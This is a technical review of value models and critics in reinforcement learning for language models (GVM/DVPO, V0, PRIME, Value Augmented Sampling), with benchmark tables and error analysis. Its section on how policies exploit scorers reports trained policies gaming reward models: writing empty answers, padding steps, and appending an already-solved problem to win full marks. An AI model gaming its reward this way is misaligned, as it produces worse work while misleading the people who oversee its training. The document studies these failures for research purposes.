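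Zhang and colleagues instead describe a language model by its record on earlier problems. Their value model, V0, predicts the model's chance of success on a new prompt from a record of typically 256 earlier prompts, each marked as solved or failed. An embedding model turns each prompt into numbers, and a small trained adapter reduces these to about 1,000 features. TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of examples, then compares the new prompt with the record. When the policy changes, developers can update the record without retraining V0.

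V0 estimates a value only for whole prompts, not for partial answers, so it couldn't replace PPO's critic at every token. Zhang and colleagues leave token-level values to future work. Their experiments still help show how much information about a policy a value model needs.

They trained three language models on mathematics with GRPO and saved about 247 versions of each. For every saved version, they estimated success rates from 10 answers per problem. One measure of V0's accuracy was how often it gave a higher prediction to a problem that a version usually solved than to one it usually failed (the AUC). The other, pairwise accuracy, was how often it correctly predicted which of two versions did better on the same problem. Guessing gets 0.5 on either. The results depended strongly on the length of the record:

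| Earlier outcomes in the record | Ranking versions on one problem | Ranking problems for one version |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.765 | 0.538 |
| 64 | 0.776 | 0.553 |
| 128 | 0.804 | 0.589 |
| 256 | 0.839 | 0.705 |
| 512 | 0.856 | 0.733 |

A record of 32 outcomes is enough to estimate a version's overall strength roughly and rank versions fairly well, but predicting which problems a version can solve took several hundred outcomes. If the GVM needed 256 sample answers of 200 tokens each, its input would be about 51,000 tokens long, 50 times the length that Huang and colleagues used. It might need fewer, because full answers may contain more information than a list of successes and failures. But a handful of answers would probably still be more useful for estimating a policy's general quality than its chances of success from a particular prefix.

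V0 did much better than a jointly trained value model on problems that neither had seen in training. It scored about 0.7 at ranking problems for all three language models, compared with 0.51 to 0.56 for the joint model. However, the joint model was a poor benchmark. Its mean squared error was between 0.27 and 0.58, whereas always predicting 0.5 would give at most 0.25. Zhang and colleagues had trained it for five passes over the data at every step, so it may have memorized the training problems.

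The joint model did much better in the test meant to resemble a normal training run, where problems could recur. But its error was still 0.098 to 0.140, compared with 0.072 to 0.099 for V0, and the two tied on one of the three language models. While the policy changed, V0's adapter also trained on data from the same run, so this test doesn't show that a fully frozen V0 would have done as well. In a more relevant test, V0 was trained on early versions of a policy and applied to later ones. Its ability to rank problems reportedly stayed stable.

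*$V_{0.5}$* (2026) combines V0's prediction with the results of a few fresh answers to the same prompt. The prediction is a prior, a starting estimate that the fresh results can correct. One simple way to combine them would be to count the prediction as a fixed number of answers. If V0 predicts 0.3 and that counts as four answers, three successes in four fresh answers raise the estimate to (0.3 × 4 + 3)/8, or about 0.53. The paper reports smaller and steadier policy gradients than with GRPO.

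The policy's own internal states are another source of information about it. Choi and colleagues compared their linear probe with full-size critics trained on the same answers, using four language models and five datasets that included coding and tool use. The probe was competitive and often more accurate, but it also had more information, because it used internal states from a finished answer that the critic in that comparison didn't see. The team still refits the probe at every training step rather than relying on policy information in the input to make retraining unnecessary.

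### When a frozen value is close enough

A frozen model that has learned the dataset's average values perfectly is still wrong wherever the current policy $\pi$ would finish differently from the writers of the data, $\mu$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the size of this error:

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\mu}(s)\big| \le \Delta(s)\, \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}_s}$$

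Here $\Delta(s)$ is the difference between the best and worst rewards that either policy could still earn from the prefix, and $\mathrm{KL}_s$ is the KL divergence between their distributions over the rest of the answer. The approximation is good if the policy stays close to the data, if few tokens remain, or if the prefix has already settled most of the answer's quality.

A KL penalty encourages the policy to stay close to the reference policy, but it may not prevent a large change in value. If policies A and B differ only in how often they write "4", the divergence of B from A after the multiplication prefix is about 0.55. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, moving from A to B adds a penalty of less than 0.03 points of reward and gains 0.4. PPO would make that change, and a value model that still predicted 0.2 would then underestimate the value by 0.4.

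The penalty also keeps the policy near the reference model, which may write differently from the models whose answers are in the preference data. In their experiments with base models, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on part of the same dataset, which should have made its answers more like those in the data. They also set a KL target of 0.1 without saying whether it applied to each token or to whole answers. If it applied to whole answers and rewards ran from 0 to 1, a prompt's value could move by at most 0.22 from its value under the reference model. At 0.1 per token, the divergence over a 300-token answer would be 30, and the same calculation would give no useful limit.

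The paper also reports results for policies trained with the GVM under weaker and stronger KL penalties. If the GVM's values went out of date as the policy drifted, the weakest penalty should have given the worst results. Across three chat benchmarks, it did worst on one (37.5, compared with 39.2 at the usual setting) and best on another (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.72). These results show no clear sign of outdated values, but the paper doesn't report how far each policy drifted, and each setting seems to have been run only once.

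The inequality gives a tighter error bound for short answers because differences between the policies accumulate over the remaining tokens. If each token contributes 0.01 to the divergence and the reward is 0 or 1, the bound is 0.22 with ten tokens left and 1 with 200 left. A frozen model should therefore be more reliable near the end of an answer than at the start.

Once an answer has refused a harmless request or stated a wrong final result, its reward may hardly depend on what follows. If every plausible ending would score between 0.7 and 0.8, the frozen value is within 0.1 of the true value for any policy. A low success rate under one policy doesn't mean that the reward would be nearly the same under every policy. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a stronger model could succeed from an opening where a weaker one would probably fail.

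Even a large error may do no harm if the frozen model still ranks the next tokens correctly. The multiplication prefix has different values under A and B, but writing "4" leads to a value of 0.8 under both, so a model fitted to A's answers would still rank the right token first for B. But the correct ranking can change as the policy learns. Suppose the writers of the data succeeded 50% of the time with algebra and 30% with geometry, while the current policy has reached 60% with algebra and 90% with geometry. A frozen model that had learned the data perfectly would still assign a higher value to the algebraic opening, and training on those values would push the policy away from geometry, its better method.

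## Training and decoding with a frozen value model

After fitting the global value model (GVM), Huang and colleagues used it to train policies, with a method they call decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO). DVPO keeps PPO's clipped objective but takes each token's advantage directly from the frozen model:

$$\hat{A}_t = Q_\phi(s_t, a_t)$$

The policy generates answers, and the GVM assigns a value to every token. The update then makes tokens with positive values more likely and tokens with negative values less likely. The GVM replaces both the critic and the reward model, and only the policy's weights change during training.

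### Benchmark results

The team started from two models that already followed instructions well and two base models that it fine-tuned itself. It compared DVPO with PPO, GRPO, DPO and ReMax, a method without a critic that uses the reward of the policy's most likely answer as a baseline. These are the scores on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's answer:

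| Method | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 3.2 3B Base | Llama 3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 32.6 | not reported | not reported |
| ReMax | 21.9 | 30.8 | 12.2 | 8.9 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 34.1 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| PPO | 19.4 | 36.3 | 13.5 | 11.7 |
| DVPO | 24.7 | 39.2 | 15.1 | 11.8 |

DVPO also scored highest with all four models on two other chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. On AlpacaEval 2, it beat PPO by nearly 8 points with both instruct models but by only 0.2 with Llama 3 8B Base. GRPO came within 0.3 points of DVPO on that benchmark with Mistral.

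The paper reports no repeated runs. With 500 prompts, a score near 38% has a standard error of about 2 points, so DVPO's 2.9-point lead over PPO with Llama 3 8B Instruct could be chance. The 5.3-point lead with Mistral is about two standard errors. DVPO also finished first in every comparison, which is harder to attribute to chance, although the three benchmarks aren't independent because they test the same trained policies.

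The savings in memory and time are clearer. With the 8-billion-parameter model, DVPO used 60.5 GB of memory per GPU and took 48 seconds per step, compared with 79 GB and 70 seconds for PPO, so it used 23% less memory and 32% less time. With the 3-billion-parameter model, it used 34% less memory and 43% less time. The paper's claim of a 30–40% memory saving therefore holds only for the smaller model. ReMax and GRPO saved nearly as much memory as DVPO, because they don't train a second model either, but they took longer per step.

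DVPO also needed fewer steps. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it did best at around 800 steps, while PPO's reward peaked at 1,250. At the measured speeds, that is about 11 hours of training for DVPO and 24 for PPO. Fitting the GVM beforehand takes about as much compute as fitting the reward model that PPO needs.

### Other explanations for the gains

The gains don't follow value accuracy closely. The Llama 3 8B GVM ranked UltraFeedback pairs 7.5 points more accurately than the PPO critic did, and the gap for Mistral was slightly smaller. Yet DVPO's lead over PPO was large with Mistral and almost nothing with Llama 3 8B Base. (The paper doesn't specify whether its Llama critic came from the base run or the instruct run.)

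DVPO also computes advantages differently from PPO. PPO's advantages include the noisy score of the finished answer, whereas DVPO's advantage for a token depends only on the GVM's prediction at that token, as if λ were 0. DVPO might therefore have trained the policy faster even if the GVM was no more accurate than the critic.

The training signal may also have differed. For the instruct models, the GVM learned from the scores of the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM. Huang and colleagues say the other methods used a reward model trained on the same data as the GVM. If that was a separate, smaller model, DVPO had better labels.

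Huang and colleagues gave all the methods the same learning rate, batch size and KL coefficient. This keeps them from favouring DVPO by tuning most of its settings more, but the same settings can suit one method better than another. For example, if GVM values are smaller than PPO's advantages, a KL coefficient of 0.05 restrains DVPO more. They did try three KL coefficients with DVPO, but report no such search for PPO. With the worst of the three, DVPO scores 37.5 on Arena-Hard and still beats PPO's 36.3, but by less than half the reported margin.

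DVPO's formula also leaves out the baseline. Their theoretical analysis subtracts one from the action value, but the method uses the raw value. By the baseline argument, this doesn't change the average update, but it can make individual updates noisier. In the multiplication example, "4" has an action value of 0.8 and the wrong tokens have 0:

| | Policy A (writes "4" 25% of the time) | Policy B (writes "4" 75% of the time) |
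|---|---|---|
| Average squared advantage, with baseline | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Average squared advantage, without baseline | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Omitting the baseline does more harm as the policy improves, because most tokens then have high values and the update raises the probability of nearly all of them. Labels centred on zero reduce the problem at first, since average values start near zero. The missing baseline probably made DVPO perform worse, so it can't be the reason DVPO did better than PPO.

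A cleaner test of accuracy would replace only PPO's critic with the frozen GVM, rescaled to predict the same rewards, and keep the reward model, λ and other settings unchanged. Any improvement in the policy would then come from the values. Huang and colleagues don't report such a run.

### When the value model becomes the objective

A frozen value model is much less risky as PPO's baseline than as DVPO's advantage. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between token X, which leads to an average reward of 0.5, and token Y, which leads to 0.6, but the GVM predicts 0.8 for X and 0.6 for Y. If PPO uses the GVM only as a baseline, with λ = 1, the GVM's errors cancel on average, and PPO learns to prefer Y because Y leads to a higher average reward.

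In DVPO, the policy learns to prefer X. At each prefix, the update increases

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_\phi(s, a)$$

and the best way to do that is to always write the token with the highest predicted value. A KL penalty softens this. If it applies separately at each token, the best trade-off is

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q_\phi(s, a)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.05 and a reference model that writes X and Y equally often, the policy would still end up writing X 98% of the time. The GVM's average prediction would rise from 0.70 to about 0.80, but the average true reward would fall from 0.55 to 0.50.

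A critic trained alongside the policy would lower its prediction for an overrated token as the policy wrote that token more often, but a frozen model can't adjust. Huang and colleagues state that DVPO inherits PPO's guarantee of steady improvement if the updates are small and the error of the frozen global value model (GVM) stays bounded. But training moves the policy towards tokens that the GVM overrates, so the error on the policy's own answers can grow.

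Even a frozen value model without errors supports only one round of improvement. If it gives the exact values for the models that wrote the data, a standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees that choosing the highest-valued tokens does at least as well as those models. Improving further requires the values of the new policy.

PPO's policy can exploit the reward model, which is also frozen. But PPO's reward model scores finished answers, as it was trained to do, while DVPO relies on a prediction at every token. The benchmark results suggest that exploitation wasn't severe in Huang and colleagues' runs, because judges not involved in training also preferred DVPO's answers. Those runs were short and used a KL penalty. In longer runs, it would help to track the frozen model's scores alongside an independent measure of quality. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) does this for a policy trained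 on competition mathematics, tracking both its scores and its true accuracy.

### Frozen and updated scorers

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares frozen and updated scorers. Its method, PRIME, trains a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and programming with two kinds of reward. A program checks each finished answer, and the scorer, a process reward model that scores the parts of an answer as well as the whole, rewards each token. As in an implicit value model, the token's reward is the log ratio of its probabilities under the scorer and a reference model. The scorer learns from whether finished answers are correct, so PRIME can update it on every batch without labels for individual steps.

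The team tried three scorers. One started as a copy of the supervised model and received further training only during reinforcement learning. The other two started from EurusPRM, a scorer already trained on 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The team froze one of these two and kept updating the other.

To measure accuracy, Cui and colleagues paired correct answers with incorrect ones and checked which the scorer rated higher. The frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy trained, while the accuracy of both updated scorers rose. The policy trained with the updated EurusPRM also earned higher training rewards and did better on test problems than the one trained with the frozen copy.

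Like the GVM, the frozen EurusPRM learned from other models' answers before policy training began. Huang and colleagues tested the GVM on other models' answers, where broad training data helps. In PRIME, by contrast, EurusPRM had to rank the answers of a policy that was still being trained, and its early lead didn't last.

Updating the scorer helped, but the model it started from also mattered. The best policy was trained with the scorer that started from the supervised model, although that scorer was not trained on any of the additional data. Cui and colleagues suggest that starting the policy and scorer from the same model, and training the scorer only on the policy's answers, reduces the mismatch between them.

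These results transfer only partly to chat. PRIME's updates used a program to check new answers, whereas RLHF would have to use a reward model that makes mistakes. PRIME also had no KL penalty, so the policy could drift further from the scorer's original data. On the other hand, the advantage always included the program's reward, so the policy never depended on the frozen scorer alone, whereas in DVPO it does.

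PRIME also provides some evidence on whether a more accurate scorer trains a better policy. Updating the scorer just before it scored each batch, instead of afterwards, made it more accurate, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

Cui and colleagues then used the same kind of scorer in two ways, as a baseline and as a reward. These are average scores on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks after 240 steps:

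| Advantage | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Program's reward only | 36.0 |
| Program's reward, with a jointly trained critic as baseline | 35.8 |
| Program's reward, with the scorer's values as baseline | 36.6 |
| Program's reward plus the scorer's token rewards | 37.8 |

They conclude that process reward models work better than value models in reinforcement learning for language models. The algebra suggests a narrower reading. Let $v_\phi$ be the sum of the scorer's token rewards so far. With no discount, the advantage in the last row is

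$$r_o(y) + \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_\phi(y_k) = r_o(y) + v_\phi(y) - v_\phi(y_{<t})$$

where $r_o$ is the program's reward. The last term depends only on the prefix, so it acts as a baseline, and it is the same baseline as in the third row. The two rows differ only in $v_\phi(y)$, the scorer's total for the finished answer, which is the same for every token in that answer. The extra 1.2 points, if they aren't chance, came from adding a second score for the whole answer to the objective. Errors in that score, unlike errors in the baseline, can change what the policy learns.

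### How policies exploit scorers

The closest example to the GVM is the scorer in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), which also predicts action values. In one experiment, the scorer had learned from 10,000 attempts at a task. As the policy trained, its process reward on validation data kept rising, but its success rate peaked and then fell. According to the paper, the policy may have drifted too far from the scorer's training data, or that data may have been too limited for the scorer to generalize well.

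Some policies earn reward in cruder ways. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B using only a process reward model's scores. With a reward model trained on human labels, the policy learned to write empty or nonsensical answers that scored highly. The researchers then trained another reward model the same way, but on machine-generated labels. The empty answers disappeared, but the policy still exploited the reward model by putting its whole solution into one long step.

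In *ScalePRM* (2025), a policy that had failed to solve a problem added a different, already solved problem to the end of its answer, and the reward model gave the whole text full marks. When the reward included an average of the step scores, the policy wrote more and more steps.

Adding up scores makes such exploitation easier. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the usual sum over future process rewards amplifies the scorer's errors and lets a policy gain from a few steps with falsely high scores. DVPO avoids this particular problem because it uses a single prediction for each token rather than a sum.

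Freezing can also protect a policy from reward hacking. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested a reward model frozen immediately after pretraining, in simple simulated environments where agents could exploit the observed reward. The policy and critic continued to learn from the frozen model. In five of seven tasks, the agent did as well on the true objective as the paper's Oracle agent. A reward model that kept learning from the observed rewards would have learned to reward the exploit. In a task where the frozen model had not captured the true reward, however, the policy exploited the model's errors and performance collapsed. Freezing is safer when the original data is more trustworthy than the new feedback.

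Huang and colleagues say that DVPO relies on the preference data to cover the relevant answers and may inherit biases from it. They add that if the GVM is refreshed periodically, the updates should be spaced to keep training stable, but they don't test any interval between updates. PRIME updates its scorer on every batch, and its results suggest that frequent updates needn't make training unstable.

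### Steering a PPO policy with its own critic

A value model can also guide a language model as it generates text, without changing the language model's weights. This is another practical test of joint critics, because a critic with inaccurate value estimates should guide the policy badly.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept the critic from PPO training and used it in Monte Carlo tree search. Before choosing each token, the search explores possible continuations: the policy proposes likely tokens, the critic evaluates the resulting prefixes, and the search uses these values to update the average for each earlier prefix on the branch. It explores promising branches more and chooses the next token based on how often it visited each option.

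The most detailed test used GPT-2 Large, an older model with under a billion parameters. The task was to continue a negative piece of text with up to 20 tokens of positive text. The reward model was a sentiment classifier.

| Method | Positive continuations (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO policy alone | 52.4 |
| Best of 50 finished texts, chosen by the critic | 51.5 |
| Best of 50 finished texts, chosen by the reward model | 72.2 |
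| Tree search guided by the reward model | 81.0 |
| Tree search guided by the critic | 86.7 |

The critic was useless for choosing among finished texts, yet it guided the search better than the reward model did. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO doesn't train the critic's output after the last token, which may partly explain why it ranked finished texts poorly. The pair-accuracy results are therefore limited evidence of how well a critic can guide a search, although Huang and colleagues averaged the critic's outputs over the whole answer rather than using only the last one.

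Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the critic worked better than the reward model in the search. It was trained on partial texts, which the reward model normally isn't, and it learned the returns of the policy it was guiding. Their experiment doesn't separate these effects. A frozen value model fitted to preference data would also be trained on partial texts, but it wouldn't necessarily learn the returns of the policy it guides.

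The critic also remained useful after much longer joint training. With five times as many PPO steps, the policy alone succeeded 75.5% of the time, and search with the critic raised this to 96.2%. With ten times as many steps, the figures were 86.3% and 96.2%. Some of the benefit comes from search itself, since search with the reward model also did well.

The critic helped much less in chat, the setting closest to Huang and colleagues' work. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged a reward of 1.72 without search, 1.70 with search guided by the reward model and 1.75 with search guided by the critic. Human judges preferred the critic-guided answers by 5 percentage points. The policy was trained with PPO for only 50 steps, and its critic started as a copy of the reward model, so the two models may not have differed much.

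These results count against a general claim that joint critics are inaccurate, but they fit Huang and colleagues' narrower explanation that a critic predicts best for outputs its own policy is likely to write. The task is also easier than mathematics, because the sentiment of a short text is often clear after a few words. Search also slows generation. Liu and colleagues roughly estimate that 50 simulations per token make it 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the search reduces this.

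### Learning the values of a fixed policy

Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, avoid joint training by leaving the language model unchanged. They sample answers from the initial model $\pi_0$, score them with a reward model, and train a separate value model to predict $\pi_0$'s returns. Unlike the GVM, this value model learns from the answers of the policy it will guide. When the language model writes, the method changes the probability of each likely next token according to its predicted value:

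$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\, e^{\,w\,V^{\pi_0}(s, a)}$$

Here $V^{\pi_0}(s, a)$ is the value of the prefix after adding token $a$, and the weight $w$ sets how strongly the values influence the choice of token. The resulting policy has the same form as the one DVPO would approach under a KL penalty at each token, but Value Augmented Sampling computes it directly instead of training towards it.

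On summarization with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, Value Augmented Sampling beat PPO in 60.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. It uses more computation than PPO to generate text, so a fairer comparison adds tree search to PPO with the same computation. Value Augmented Sampling still won 57.0% of the time. It performed about as well as choosing the best of 128 complete answers, which uses at least six times as much computation.

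Han and colleagues attribute PPO's weaker results to the difficulty of training the policy and critic together. On chat data, they found PPO unstable after trying three codebases and more than 20 hyperparameter settings. But the methods they compared differ in policy as well as value model, and PPO's problems could have other causes. For conciseness in summarization, PPO earned a higher reward but GPT-4 judged its summaries worse, which suggests that the policy exploited the reward model rather than that the critic estimated values poorly.

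Their best evidence on accuracy comes from a test that varied only the amount of training data for the value model. They measured its error against the average reward of ten completions per partial answer:

| Training examples | Mean squared error | Reward of the guided model |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.852 | 0.287 |
| 64,000 | 0.811 | 0.355 |
| 96,000 | 0.676 | 0.411 |

The reward rose as the error fell. This supports the common assumption that better value estimates improve a policy, at least when the estimates directly guide its choices. The test was small, with three value models, and it measured success by the same reward that the method was maximizing.

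The benefit may also depend on the base model. Xie and colleagues note that a value model can steer some base models better than others, and they build a different base model for each combination of user preferences.

Even exact values for the initial model can lead to a worse choice. *Q♯* (2025) proves that Value Augmented Sampling and a similar method, Controlled Decoding, don't in general find the policy with the best balance of reward and KL divergence. Suppose token L always leads to a reward of 0.6, while token R leads to a later choice between rewards of 1 and 0, and the initial model picks each half the time. The initial model's values for L and R are then 0.6 and 0.5, so strong guidance favours L, even though the same guidance would lead to the right choice after R and a reward of 1.

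DVPO has the same limitation if its GVM was trained on text from writers who chose correctly only half the time. A critic that keeps training could raise its estimate of R's value as the policy got better at the later choice, provided the policy still sampled R often enough.
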